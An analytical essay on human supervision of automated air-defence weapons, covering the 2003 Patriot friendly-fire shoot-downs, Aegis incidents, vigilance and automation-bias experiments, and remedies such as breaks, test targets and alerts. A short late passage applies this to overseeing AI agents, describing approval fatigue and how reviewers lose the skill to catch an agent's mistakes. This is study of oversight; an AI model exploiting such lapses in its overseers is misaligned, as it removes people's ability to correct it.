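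The argument doesn't show that the middle is worse than either end, although the phrase suggests it is. An operator who stops only a third of wrong engagements is still better than no operator, as long as vetoing correct engagements does less harm than stopping the wrong ones prevents. The middle becomes the worst choice if having an operator leads the Army to accept software that it would never allow to run alone. Hawley gives some reason to think this happens. He writes that officials treat the requirement for human control as met when there is "a warm body at the system's control station".

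Hawley had also predicted the trouble in an unpublished 1992 paper on how automation would affect air-defence crews. After the war, a specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that he had predicted everything that happened to Patriot. His diagnosis wasn't hindsight, since he wrote the paper eleven years before the accidents. But he was not a neutral investigator, because he had been arguing against the automatic mode for most of his career. He also says that his field is good at predicting what kinds of errors will occur but very weak at predicting how many or when.

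### The competing explanations

The first shortfall on the Defense Science Board's list was the identification equipment. Encrypted IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The second was the poor links between Patriot, radar aircraft and the Navy's ships, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The third was Patriot's displays, software and operating philosophy. Closer attention at the console would not have fixed a transponder or a missing data link, but an operator who knew how often IFF failed might have given less weight to the Tornado's lack of an IFF reply.

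Short and narrow training made the crews less able to question what they saw. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot's control officers had spent twelve years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley adds that the Army cut its crews' training and experience level after the 1991 Gulf War. The Army's own board criticised rote drills and wrote of a "fascination with and blind faith in technology".

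That faith had some basis, since Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or death. Slower, more sceptical crews might have saved two aircraft but let a missile through.

The Army had built Patriot's automatic procedures for heavy missile attacks, which made them a poor fit for Iraq, where there were nine missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. When friendly aircraft far outnumber targets, even very rare mistakes make up a large share of what the weapon selects. Two of Patriot's eleven engagements were wrong, or 18%, although that was only about one wrong engagement for every 20,000 flights. A crew who judged Patriot by its record against missiles would have had no reason to expect so many of its engagements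 to be mistakes.

The table applies the steps from the first section, in which an operator has to notice, understand, decide and act, to both accidents.

| Step | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The crew saw the track and challenged it | The director saw the track |
| Understand | Wrong: the symbol and the missing IFF reply agreed with each other | Wrong twice: about the track, and about what the batteries would do |
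| Decide | To fire in self-defence | To prepare, not to fire |
| Act | Launched within about a minute | Gave an order that caused a launch, and did not abort it |

Both accidents began with a failure of understanding. The people involved did notice what the weapon had selected, whereas experiments on long watches measure failures to notice. Earlier attention could have helped in the Tornado case, because a crew that had followed the aircraft from the Iraqi border might have recognised that it was returning home, but this crew's missing equipment limited its view of the airspace. In the F/A-18 case, the director needed to pay more attention to the weapon's setting than to the sky.

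Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, interviewed 29 Patriot operators, trainers and evaluators and asked them to rank eight problems by how much harm each could do to a mission. Here too, an incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked as the most harmful, with an average score of 6.9 out of 8, compared with 4.3 for poor awareness of the system's mode and 3.0 for automation bias.

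Most of the soldiers said that training since 2003 had stressed the danger of automation bias so heavily that they would not simply defer to the machine. They may be right, but people are bad at judging their own bias, and the most technically expert soldiers worried about automation bias more than the others did. Vigilance was not on the list of problems to be ranked, so the ranking doesn't show how important it is. However, Drzymala and colleagues found that experienced soldiers linked long periods on the system with declining vigilance and greater reliance on automation. They put a typical period of duty in a war zone at 12 to 24 hours, far longer than the watches in Mackworth's experiments, and noted that crews rarely monitor for that long until they deploy.

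### Aegis, and errors in which people gave the order

Aegis, the air-defence system on US Navy cruisers and destroyers, also has a supervised mode, but crews can apply it more selectively. The ship's officers write rules, called doctrine statements, that set which tracks the system may engage and how much people take part. Under the most automatic setting, the ship fires at anything that matches the chosen profile unless someone stops it. A captain can restrict that setting to fast, low missiles from one direction and leave every aircraft to the crew. The system also has a separate switch that blocks all firing.

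In principle, supervising Aegis requires less vigilance than supervising Patriot in its all-or-none automatic mode, because officers do much of the thinking before the watch begins, when they have time. But this doesn't show that Aegis is safer in practice, because ships and land batteries face different traffic, and the best-known Aegis accidents happened when people decided to fire.

In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The captain authorised the launch. Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but members of the crew, under stress, misread the data and reported that it was descending towards the ship.

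The cruiser Gettysburg, which fired on friendly jets in December 2024, is also an Aegis ship, and its captain also ordered the shots. They destroyed one F/A-18, whose two aviators ejected. The Navy's investigation, released a year later, faulted the captain's decision to fire as well as the ship's identification equipment and training. Operators moved from supervised to approval mode would still find it difficult to read a crowded display at short notice.

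An Iranian air-defence crew near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in January 2020, firing two missiles at it minutes after take-off and killing 176 people. Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops a few hours earlier and was expecting a counter-attack, so the crew's situation was even less like a long, dull watch. Iran's investigators reported that the crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign its radar, so the airliner seemed to be coming from another direction. A Revolutionary Guards commander said that the operator could not reach his superiors and had ten seconds to decide.

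These accounts come from authorities with an interest in blaming one operator. If they are broadly right, boredom did not cause the mistake, because the operator was already expecting an attack. Warnings can save a crew from having to keep watch through quiet hours, but a crew that expects missiles will need less evidence to believe it has found one. It will then be quicker to fire in approval mode and slower to veto in supervised mode.

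### Bored operators in drone simulations

Accidents show how people failed but seldom what they were doing in the hours before, whereas simulations can record both. In the drone experiment mentioned earlier, 131 university students each supervised four simulated aircraft for two hours. The researchers kept the workload low to make the session tiring in the way a dull job is.

In one task, the students looked at pictures of tanks in which a program had marked the ones it classified as enemies. The friendly and enemy tanks differed only slightly in shape. The program recommended whether to authorise a strike, and the student had 20 seconds to accept or reverse the recommendation. The program was right 87% of the time for about half of the students and 60% of the time for the others.

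With the less reliable program, accuracy held up for the first 45 minutes, fell for the next hour and then recovered completely in the last 15 minutes. Its lowest point was about two standard deviations below its starting level. With the more reliable program, the clearest decline in the second hour lasted only about 30 minutes. In an easier task, in which students counted coloured shapes, accuracy in the second hour stayed close to its starting level.

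The decline in the tank task supports the dilemma's third premise, although it began later than the half-hour limit that Hawley and colleagues cite. The recovery at the end counts against the idea that people simply run out of attention. The students could see on the map that the session was nearly over and seem to have made a final effort. Operators on a real watch also know when their shift ends, but knowing this does not help them respond to an attack in the middle of it.

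The results on trust were more surprising, because in the tank task the students accepted fewer of the program's recommendations as they tired, even when the program was usually right. If boredom breeds complacency, they should have accepted more. The researchers suggested that tired people may see checking a recommendation as another chore and start to ignore the program altogether. The same habit could have the opposite result in supervised mode, where an operator who ignores the machine lets it fire.

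The students also had to respond to each recommendation, and in the tank task one arrived about every two minutes. Such frequent decisions may have kept them more alert than a quiet air-defence console would. Two earlier drone simulations are consistent with this. In 2005, Gunn and colleagues found that people became worse at detecting threat warnings within about half an hour. In 2007, Parsons and colleagues found no such decline when participants could destroy each threat they detected.

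*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) used a more boring task. Participants supervised a group of simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours and were prompted for input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) gives fuller figures for an experiment of the same design from the same laboratory. In that experiment, thirty people, three at a time, sat in a mock control room with snacks, magazines, phones and an internet connection. They had to find targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. Each received 125 dollars, and the best performer won a 250-dollar gift card.

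Camera recordings showed that, on average, participants concentrated on the display for 34% of the time, watched it while doing something else for 22%, and paid it no attention for 44%. Concentration fell until the third hour and then levelled off. This agrees with the third premise, and it happened even though the participants knew that they were being filmed and that there was a prize.

Their performance fits the dilemma much less well. The second-best participant scored only 1% below the winner despite being distracted for almost a third of the session, and looked back at the display at regular intervals, often enough to help the automation when necessary. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the session. Cummings and colleagues also report that reaction times "generally decreased" over the four hours, which would mean people responded faster while paying less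 attention.

Hart found that people who concentrated more tended to do better at finding and destroying targets, but the correlation was modest, at 0.37, and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. On every schedule, participants spent about 11% of the session operating the system, although their required tasks took less than 2%. The extra activity was associated with better searching but worse tracking, because it interrupted a job that the automation did well by itself. An air-defence operator who makes unnecessary adjustments at the console to stay awake could do similar harm.

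Cummings asked in comments to MIT News, "Can you get people to pay attention enough, at the right time"? Vane had asked a similar question about Patriot in 2004, and Cummings's experiment suggests a more hopeful answer than Hawley's. The experiment also weakens the second premise, that operators must choose between constant attention and a late reaction, since some of her best participants neither paid constant attention nor reacted late.

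Whether regular glances would work with a weapon depends on the length of the veto window. Suppose an operator looks at the display once every C seconds and, having looked, needs t seconds to understand and respond. Without an alarm, the operator can stop a wrong engagement only by happening to look within the first W − t seconds of the window. The chance of that is

(W − t) / C,

up to a maximum of 1. With a look every minute, a response time of 8 seconds and Patriot's 15-second window, it is 7/60, or about 12%. If the window lasted 100 seconds, the operator would always look in time. In Cummings's simulation, a late response usually cost points and the target was still there to be found. An interceptor missile gives no such second chance once it has hit.

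An alarm would prompt the operator to look, but they would still have to make sense of the scene. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012), people completed two four-hour sessions, one with alerts and one without. The alerts seemed to help those who were distracted much of the time but might not suit those who could concentrate for long periods, so one arrangement may not work for a whole crew.

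The experiment closest to Vane's minute of panic came from the same laboratory. In *The impact of rapid transitions in mental workload*, Boyer had 30 people monitor a simulated missile-defence system for three hours. Missiles appeared twice, and participants had 100 seconds to assign defences to them. The first attack came after 40, 100 or 160 minutes, and was either easy or hard. Boyer also used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen in the front of the brain, as a sign of mental effort.

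Participants whose first attack came after 100 minutes showed a weaker brain response than those attacked earlier or later, and those who faced a hard attack at that point performed worse than the other groups. One of the best predictors of performance was what participants had been paying attention to just before the attack. This directly supports the fourth premise, because it links a lapse during the quiet period to a worse response in the emergency.

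The evidence is thin, however. Thirty people were divided among three attack times and two levels of difficulty, leaving about five in each combination, so one or two weak performers could have produced the result. The group attacked after 160 minutes had waited longest but did not do worst, which is hard to reconcile with attention that keeps declining. Boyer, Cummings and colleagues say in *Investigating Mental Workload Changes in a Long Duration Supervisory Control Task* that the people who did badly were at their lowest point of engagement and readiness. Perhaps those attacked later had begun to expect something to happen before the session ended.

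The participants in Boyer's study also had to mount a defence themselves, rather than notice that a machine was attacking the wrong target. They knew that an experiment about missile defence would probably include missiles. A crew watching for a wrong engagement has less to prepare for and must wait much longer.

### Why the accidents do not give an error rate

The Army Research Laboratory described Patriot's record in 2003 as an "unacceptable fratricide rate" of 18% of engagements. This figure is the share of targets engaged by Patriot that were friendly, not the rate at which supervisors fail. It is also very uncertain because it is based on only 11 engagements, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52% for the underlying rate.

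How well operators supervise depends on how many of the weapon's wrong selections they stop. If F is the number that they fail to stop and S the number that they stop,

operator failure rate = F / (F + S).

Suppose that both accidents count as failures, so that F is 2. The failure rate then depends entirely on S:

| Wrong selections that crews stopped | Operator failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
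| 2 | 50% |
| 18 | 10% |
| 198 | 1% |

No public count of S exists for the 2003 war. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so there was ample opportunity for wrong selections that crews caught, though there may have been very few. Hawley mentions reports of "close calls" in automatic mode during the 1991 Gulf War, but these were anecdotes, and a near miss may leave no record. Nobody has published how often crews vetoed a correct engagement, either.

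The accident rate over time is a more useful figure. The coalition had up to 62 batteries in the field during about 30 days of fighting, or some 1,860 battery-days if all were active throughout. Two wrong engagements is one per 930 battery-days, fairly close to the 1,500 assumed for the hypothetical battery. With only two events, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 260 to 7,700. It reflects the software, the IFF equipment, the rules and the crews together, so a fall in the number of accidents after 2003 would not by itself show that crews had become more vigilant.

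Looking only at accidents can also mislead about causes. The Army had trained the crews in both shoot-downs to trust Patriot, but it had presumably trained the crews in the nine engagements that went well the same way. To show that trust caused the accidents, investigators would need to compare how crews who trusted the system and crews who questioned it handled similar tracks. Hawley comes closest to such evidence when he reports that errors like those of 2003 kept recurring in later Patriot tests, especially when events departed from the script. Such tests could yield a real failure rate, because the organisers know which selections are wrong and can record every one that a crew stops.

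Even F is debatable. The crew that shot down the Tornado may have approved the launch, in which case they did not fail to veto it. In the F/A-18 case, the director gave an order that unintentionally served as approval, and the Army's board and Hawley judged his later chance to abort differently. The war produced two, one or no failures of supervision, depending on how one classifies these decisions.

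## Measures meant to keep the operator ready

It is hard to tell how much any remedy has improved the record of air-defence crews, because there is no public count of the wrong engagements they stop. Most trials have involved other people who watch screens for rare events, such as baggage screeners and sonar operators. Each remedy also deals with only part of the problem. For example, a measure that keeps operators awake may not help them understand the weapon.

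### Shorter watches and rest breaks

Breaks are meant to counter the decline in attention during a watch. A half-hour break restored performance completely in Mackworth's clock experiment, but trials in real jobs have given weaker results. European rules require airport screeners to rest for ten minutes or change tasks after 20 minutes of inspecting X-ray images. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, tested this limit at an international airport for four months. They let 22 screeners work for up to an hour while 19 kept to the usual routine. The first group's detection rate held steady except when they were inspecting many images a minute. Then they sped up and missed more as the session went on.

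These screeners could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about someone who has to stay. An earlier airport study that Buser and colleagues describe also found a decline only at a fast pace, where detection fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) summarises a laboratory experiment in which screeners who worked for an hour without breaks detected as much as those who rested every 20 minutes.

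Breaks probably matter more at an air-defence console than in mammogram reading. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, which contrasts reading mammograms with watching radar, found that radiologists mostly improved during a session. A radiologist can look at an image for as long as necessary. A weapon's selection of a target is more like a radar signal, which may be brief and comes at a time the watcher doesn't choose.

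The review *Rostering in Air Traffic Control* concludes that controllers need a break after every two hours of continuous work. It also cites two studies in which the benefit lasted only the first half-hour back at work. On a two-hour watch, an operator would spend three-quarters of the time without that benefit. What people do during the break may matter less, since rest and exercise restored vigilance about equally in *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement*.

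Alternating half-hours of watching and rest doubles the staff needed for each seat, unless operators have other useful work to do between watches. Canada's defence research agency, DRDC, warned in *Use of Vibrotactile Stimulation for Sustaining Attention of UAV Operators* (2014) that rest breaks and performance feedback are effective but may not be practical for real drone crews.

Rotation also creates handovers. If an incoming operator needs two minutes to understand the air picture, half-hour watches leave the weapon poorly supervised for 96 minutes a day, or 6.7% of the time. Two-hour watches reduce this to 1.7%. The outgoing operator could stay for those two minutes, but commanders have to plan for the overlap and forbid handovers during a raid.

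### Inserted test targets

An operator who almost never sees a wrong engagement gets little practice at catching one. Airport screeners have the same problem with bombs, so airports use threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to between 1 and 4% of the bags on the screen, then tells the screener whether they found it. The extra targets counter the low-prevalence effect, and the feedback gives screeners a reason to keep looking. The idea predates airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of radar monitors.

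The most relevant trial comes from sonar. In *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection*, Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994) describe four experiments in which they added artificial signals to a sonar display and gave participants feedback. Participants detected targets much faster, and the benefit generally grew with time on watch. They looked at the display for longer, became readier to report a target and got better at telling targets from noise. The higher number of signals did not fully explain the improvement. False alarms rose modestly, but participants quickly recognised most of them as mistakes. A fifth experiment confirmed the benefit with trained sonar operators and prototype displays.

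This is good evidence because the method reduced both lapses and reluctance in military operators. But unlike a false sonar report, which can be withdrawn, a needless veto may let a missile through.

The frequency of tests would also change what a weapon operator expects. At the invented battery from earlier sections, which engages a target every 30 days, one false selection per shift would mean 90 tests for each real engagement. About 99% of selections would then be wrong, and the operator would learn to veto them without checking, even when a real missile came. The tests would have to include many correct selections that the operator should let through.

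Tests on a live weapon are also dangerous. A test target is a track with no object behind it, and such a track began the sequence that destroyed the Navy F/A-18 in 2003. Engineers would have to make sure that no test could reach the launchers and that test targets disappeared from the screen as soon as a real threat arrived.

Test targets can also measure how well someone is watching, though slowly. Buser found that a reasonably reliable score for one screener takes about 100 tests, or 100 shifts at one test per shift. The tests also have to look real. In Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, nearly one image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray, and screeners spotted these threats more easily. The overall effect was small. Realistic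 alignment would have raised the miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%.

### Handing some tasks back

Adaptive automation is meant to ease the out-of-the-loop problem by changing the machine's share of the work while the system runs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes it as a promising way to reduce complacency, loss of situation awareness and the decline of manual skills.

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* tested one version of this allocation in a flight simulation. Participants steered and managed fuel for three 30-minute sessions while an automatic routine handled the engine task. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes and then handed it back. Hilburn writes that early research of this kind suggested benefits for both monitoring and manual skill. Most of it used control and monitoring tasks,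 so it is weaker evidence about judgements such as whether an aircraft is hostile.

A battery could apply the idea during quiet hours by having the crew classify passing aircraft before the computer showed its answer. The crew would get practice on real tracks, and any disagreement with the computer would show that one of them was wrong while nothing was at stake. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reports that a British defence research centre similarly proposed having operators search for defined objects or examine anomalies. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley told her that such tasks have to be meaningful.

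The main risk is confusion about who is doing what, as in the F/A-18 accident. Changing the division of work often would make such mistakes more likely. An automatic trigger can also work against its purpose, because a system that takes over tasks whenever the crew is overloaded would do so at the start of a raid, when its selections most need checking. Asking the crew only for a second opinion avoids both problems because the computer's role never changes.

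### Monitoring the operator's eyes, heart or brain

Fixed shifts don't account for differences in how quickly operators tire. Sensors could instead show when an operator is losing attention, so that a colleague can take over. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* found that a heart signal related to the body's regulation of effort was informative about performance on a vigilance task. The pattern varied greatly between people, so each operator would need an individual baseline rather than a shared alarm level.

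Pupil size also has limits as a measure of workload. In Hilburn's work, pupils were about the same size in heavy traffic whether people worked by hand or with automation, perhaps because the pupil response had already reached its maximum. If so, this measure would be least informative during a raid. Boyer's brain measurements during simulated missile defence are more encouraging, but that experiment was very small.

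Even an accurate attention sensor is useful only if there is an effective way to respond when attention lapses. DRDC looked at vibration as a way to help drone operators sustain attention, which requires fewer staff than bringing in a relief operator. None of these signals shows whether someone has understood the scene. The people involved in both Patriot accidents had noticed the track, so an eye tracker would probably have rated them as attentive.

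### Displays that keep the reasons in view

A better display could have helped the Patriot crew understand why the system had classified the British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. By keeping the reasons in view, it might have shown how broad that target profile was and that the battery lacked the codes for the simpler IFF check. The crew would then have seen that part of the evidence for a hostile target resulted from equipment the battery was missing.

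Such a display saves time only if people can read it within the veto window. Puscas attributes the Vincennes crew's mistake about Iran Air Flight 655 partly to an overly complex Aegis display. But a simpler screen can hide the complexity of the situation from the person who has to judge it. Hawley and colleagues describe how filtering information can keep skilled operators from finding the cues they need and novices from ever learning which cues matter.

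Software that learns from examples doesn't classify by a written rule, so its reasons are harder to display. Puscas discusses dashboards that show part of how such software reached its conclusion, but warns that they add complexities of their own and can compromise human control. An explanation can also be wrong, and a plausible list of reasons beside a mistaken label may make the operator more confident in that label. The display therefore needs to show contrary and missing evidence as prominently as the evidence for attacking.

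### Alerts before a target is selected

An early alert would give the operator more time than the veto window allows. In a graded system, a track might change colour when it begins to resemble a target profile, and a sound might follow if the computer is about to select it. But wrong engagements are rare, so even an accurate alert system would produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose that 1 engagement in 100 is wrong, and that an alert flags 95% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. In 10,000 engagements:

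- 100 are wrong, and the alert flags 95 of them;
- 9,900 are right, and the alert flags 495 of them;
- the operator therefore gets 590 alerts, of which 95, or about 16%, are true.

In general, if p is the share of engagements that are wrong, h the share of wrong ones flagged and f the share of right ones flagged, then

share of alerts that are true = ph / [ph + (1 − p)f].

Most of the alerts an operator receives are therefore false. About one operator in six would get ten false alerts before the first true one. Each check that finds nothing takes effort and makes the next check seem less worthwhile. During a raid, the operator also has other things to do, so ignoring an alert has an immediate benefit and usually causes no visible harm.

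Operators should still check these alerts. A flagged engagement has a 16% chance of being wrong, 16 times the average, so checking six alerts finds about as many errors as checking 100 engagements at random. But an alert alone is rarely enough to justify a veto. If wrongly vetoing an engagement does as much harm as wrongly allowing one, a veto is justified only when the chance of error is above 50%.

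An alert that the operator often ignores can be worse than no alert. For example, an operator might stop 40% of wrong engagements without an alert. With an alert that flags 95% of wrong engagements, the operator might look only at flagged engagements and judge 80% of those they check correctly. They would then stop 76% of wrong engagements (0.95 × 0.80) if they checked every alert, but fewer than 40% if they checked less than about 53% of alerts.

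Better discrimination mainly helps by cutting false alerts, as this table shows for the same 10,000 engagements.

| Wrong engagements flagged | Right engagements flagged | Total alerts | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 590 | 16% |
| 99% | 5% | 594 | 17% |
| 83% | 1% | 182 | 46% |
| 95% | 1% | 194 | 49% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 105 | 91% |

Catching nearly all of the remaining errors, as in the second row, barely changes how likely an alert is to be true. The third row shows the original detector with a stricter threshold, using results calculated from the bell-curve model of signal detection. Nearly half of the alerts are then true, but the detector misses 17 wrong engagements instead of 5. Only a better detector, as in the last two rows, can reduce false alerts without missing more wrong engagements.

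An earlier alert makes the problem worse because the system then has to judge every aircraft in the area. At the 2003 rate of about one wrong engagement per 20,000 flights, an alert that covered every flight with the original error rates would give about 1,000 false alerts for each true one. A second stage with the same accuracy could reduce this to about 55, but only if it used independent evidence, because two stages that rely on the same radar data will tend to make the same mistakes. A designer can still use a change of colour for the early stage and keep the sound for the few tracks that pass both.

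Hawley and colleagues cite research suggesting that an aid less than 75% reliable is worse than none. That threshold is hard to apply to alert systems because their reliability can be measured in more than one way. The system in the example classifies 95% of engagements correctly, but 84% of its alerts are false. Operators need to know both numbers and the conditions in which the system tends to fail.

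In the example, letting the software block engagements automatically would stop most of the wrong ones but also 5% of the correct ones, which could be disastrous against ballistic missiles. Passing the doubtful cases to a person makes sense only if that person has time to check them and knows enough to judge them better than the software.

### Hawley's case for expertise

Hawley considers that knowledge the main requirement, and the Army had not provided it. The Army's board of inquiry into the 2003 accidents called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training. Hawley argues that rote drills make operators as brittle as the software. He wants crews to learn from "tough cases" that force them to work out when the machine is wrong.

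Hawley and colleagues recommend training operators on many scenarios with unannounced problems, followed by a review in which an expert explains why each decision was good or bad. Adding the Tornado and F/A-18 accidents to the syllabus is not enough, because they warn that a surprise becomes routine once everyone has practised it, and that trainees start to "game" a scenario after about three uses. Airline pilots handled familiar emergencies poorly when these came unexpectedly, which also supports this approach.

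Such training takes time. Hawley and colleagues cite an estimate that a beginner needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in a complex activity. They compared how long people trained for similar jobs in the mid-2000s:

| Job | Approximate time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot control officer | 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted assistant | 9 months |
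| Israeli Patriot control officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller for aircraft en route | 28 to 40 months |

Israeli operators also took periodic practical exams, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically. The comparison supports the claim that American training was short, but it covers training times, not error rates, so it can't show how many wrong engagements longer preparation prevents. Air traffic controllers also practise their main skill every day at work, while a Patriot operator may wait years for a real engagement.

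Keeping operators in the job for a long time matters for the same reason. Hawley complains that the Army moves people out of operating jobs before they become proficient. Time at the console can also teach a crew where the machine is reliable and where it needs checking. Crews may need to practise without automation first, because novices have few chances to develop judgement when the console does most of the work.

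Hawley also wants air-defence units to behave more like "high-reliability organisations", a term that Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe use for groups such as nuclear submarine crews and air traffic control centres. These organisations investigate near misses as signs of a wider fault, distrust simple explanations and stay informed about front-line work. They also expect errors, train people to recover from them and let the person with the most expertise decide, regardless of rank. A Patriot unit run this way would have treated the close calls of 1991 as warnings.

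Weick and Sutcliffe's examples are organisations with good records, which makes it hard to tell which habits produced the success. The habits are also hard to keep up. People struggle to stay wary for years, and some of these groups had to build subcultures that put them at odds with their parent organisations. Hawley thought Patriot units did not qualify as organisations of this kind in 2003 and still did not when he wrote in 2017.

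After the accidents, the Army accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight to decisions to fire, and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. But it did not lengthen training substantially, and Hawley was "no longer sure" what adequate training would mean for this job. His doubt is reasonable, because expertise mostly helps people understand a scene once they are looking at it. An expert will still get bored on a watch when nothing happens, perhaps sooner than a novice who finds the console interesting.

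### The same difficulty with AI agents

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe a similar problem in supervising AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer": people who rely on an agent lose the skill and awareness they need to notice its mistakes. Users who must approve one action after another also develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading what they approve.

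Approval fatigue is most relevant to the operator of a swarm in approval mode, who could receive requests every few seconds. An air-defence operator in supervised mode instead has too few decisions to make, although loss of skill affects both. Hawley made much of the same argument earlier in his account of Patriot crews. The paper adds a set of proposals but does not test them.

Several of those proposals already appear in this older research, including breaks, rotation, regular practice without automation and planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues add that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of operator or retraining. They point out that these measures don't depend on people noticing their own tiredness. They also suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same. This would suit approval mode but not supervised mode, where careful supervision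 often leaves no record. They acknowledge that such tracking is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure, for instance by waiting a few seconds before approving.

### Which measures have evidence from weapon operators

Inserting test targets has the strongest support from experiments with military operators, but those operators were sonar crews, who search for targets themselves and don't supervise a weapon that fires. The evidence for expertise comes most directly from Patriot crews, but it consists of interviews, observation and accident inquiries, not a controlled comparison of training methods.

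| Measure | Main basis for it |
|---|---|
| Breaks and rotation | Laboratory volunteers, baggage screeners and air traffic controllers |
| Inserted test targets | Trained sonar operators and baggage screeners |
| Handing tasks back | Participants in flight simulations |
| Monitoring eyes, heart or brain | Laboratory volunteers, including a small missile-defence simulation |
| Displays that show reasons | Analysis of the Vincennes and Patriot accidents, and experience with other automation |
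| Graded alerts | Simulations, research on unreliable aids, and the arithmetic of rare events |
| Expertise and high-reliability habits | Patriot crews, pilots and organisations with good safety records |

The Army could compare several of these measures in its operational tests of new Patriot software. For example, it could check whether crews with longer training or a different display stop more of the errors that arise there. The tests would be less useful for judging breaks or operator monitoring unless the crews first sat through a long, uneventful watch.

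## Ways to control the weapon without relying on a watchful operator

Training, breaks and better displays are meant to make operators better at stepping in. Other proposals aim to rely less on operators stepping in. These include requiring a person's approval for every attack, restricting what the weapon can do, making the important judgements before activation, and requiring the machine to be safe even if no operator intervenes. A mass missile attack is a difficult case for all of these proposals.

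### Approval for every attack

In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Noel Sharkey ranks five levels of human control over weapons, from most to least. Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons. His levels come from the same field of research as Sheridan's scale, which runs in the same order.

| Level | Division of work | Sharkey's verdict |
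|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person has time to deliberate |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks a target with nobody involved | Unacceptable |

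In supervised mode (level 4), the weapon attacks unless an operator vetoes the target within a short time. Sharkey objects to this mainly on psychological grounds. Time pressure disrupts slow, deliberate thinking and leaves operators relying on fast, automatic thinking, which suppresses doubt, favours whatever the computer suggests and builds a story from the evidence in view. An operator who sees a man firing a rifle may take him for a fighter, and a short veto window leaves no time to look around and notice the wolf hunting the man's goats. Sharkey adds that a weapon that attacks unless somebody objects undermines the presumptions in the laws of war that protect civilians.

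He blames the Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 on requiring operators to veto attacks quickly. They are a poor example, since the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and the F/A-18 accident began with an order that had an unintended effect. His general point about short decision times doesn't depend on those accidents.

Sharkey also rejects ordinary approval, level 3, because operators may accept the computer's choice without looking for contrary evidence. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, is more favourable to approval, calling it a "natural fail-safe" because the weapon stops after each engagement and waits. Suppose a fault makes a weapon attack a friendly vehicle every 20 seconds, and the operator needs a minute to work out what is wrong. In that minute the weapon can attack three vehicles in supervised mode, but only those the operator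 approves in approval mode.

Requiring approval also means that the weapon holds its fire when the operator is distracted or asleep. But the request comes without warning, so an operator who has been relaxing still has to understand the scene suddenly. If the target is an incoming missile, answering too late can be as deadly as answering wrongly.

### How often people approve a machine's mistakes

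The older experiments on automation bias are discouraging. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes one in which people watched gauges while doing a tracking task. An automated aid sometimes gave wrong advice, and 39 of the 40 participants made errors by following it, although they could have checked it against other information. Sharkey cites an experiment by Cummings in which people supervised and redirected Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, people who only had to approve it were significantly less accurate.

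Newer work suggests the size of the problem depends on who the operator is. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft was their own country's or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

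The researchers estimated that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make operators defer to the machine more than no course would. However, the study did not assign participants their backgrounds, so another difference between the groups may explain the pattern. Changing an answer is also right when the advice is correct.

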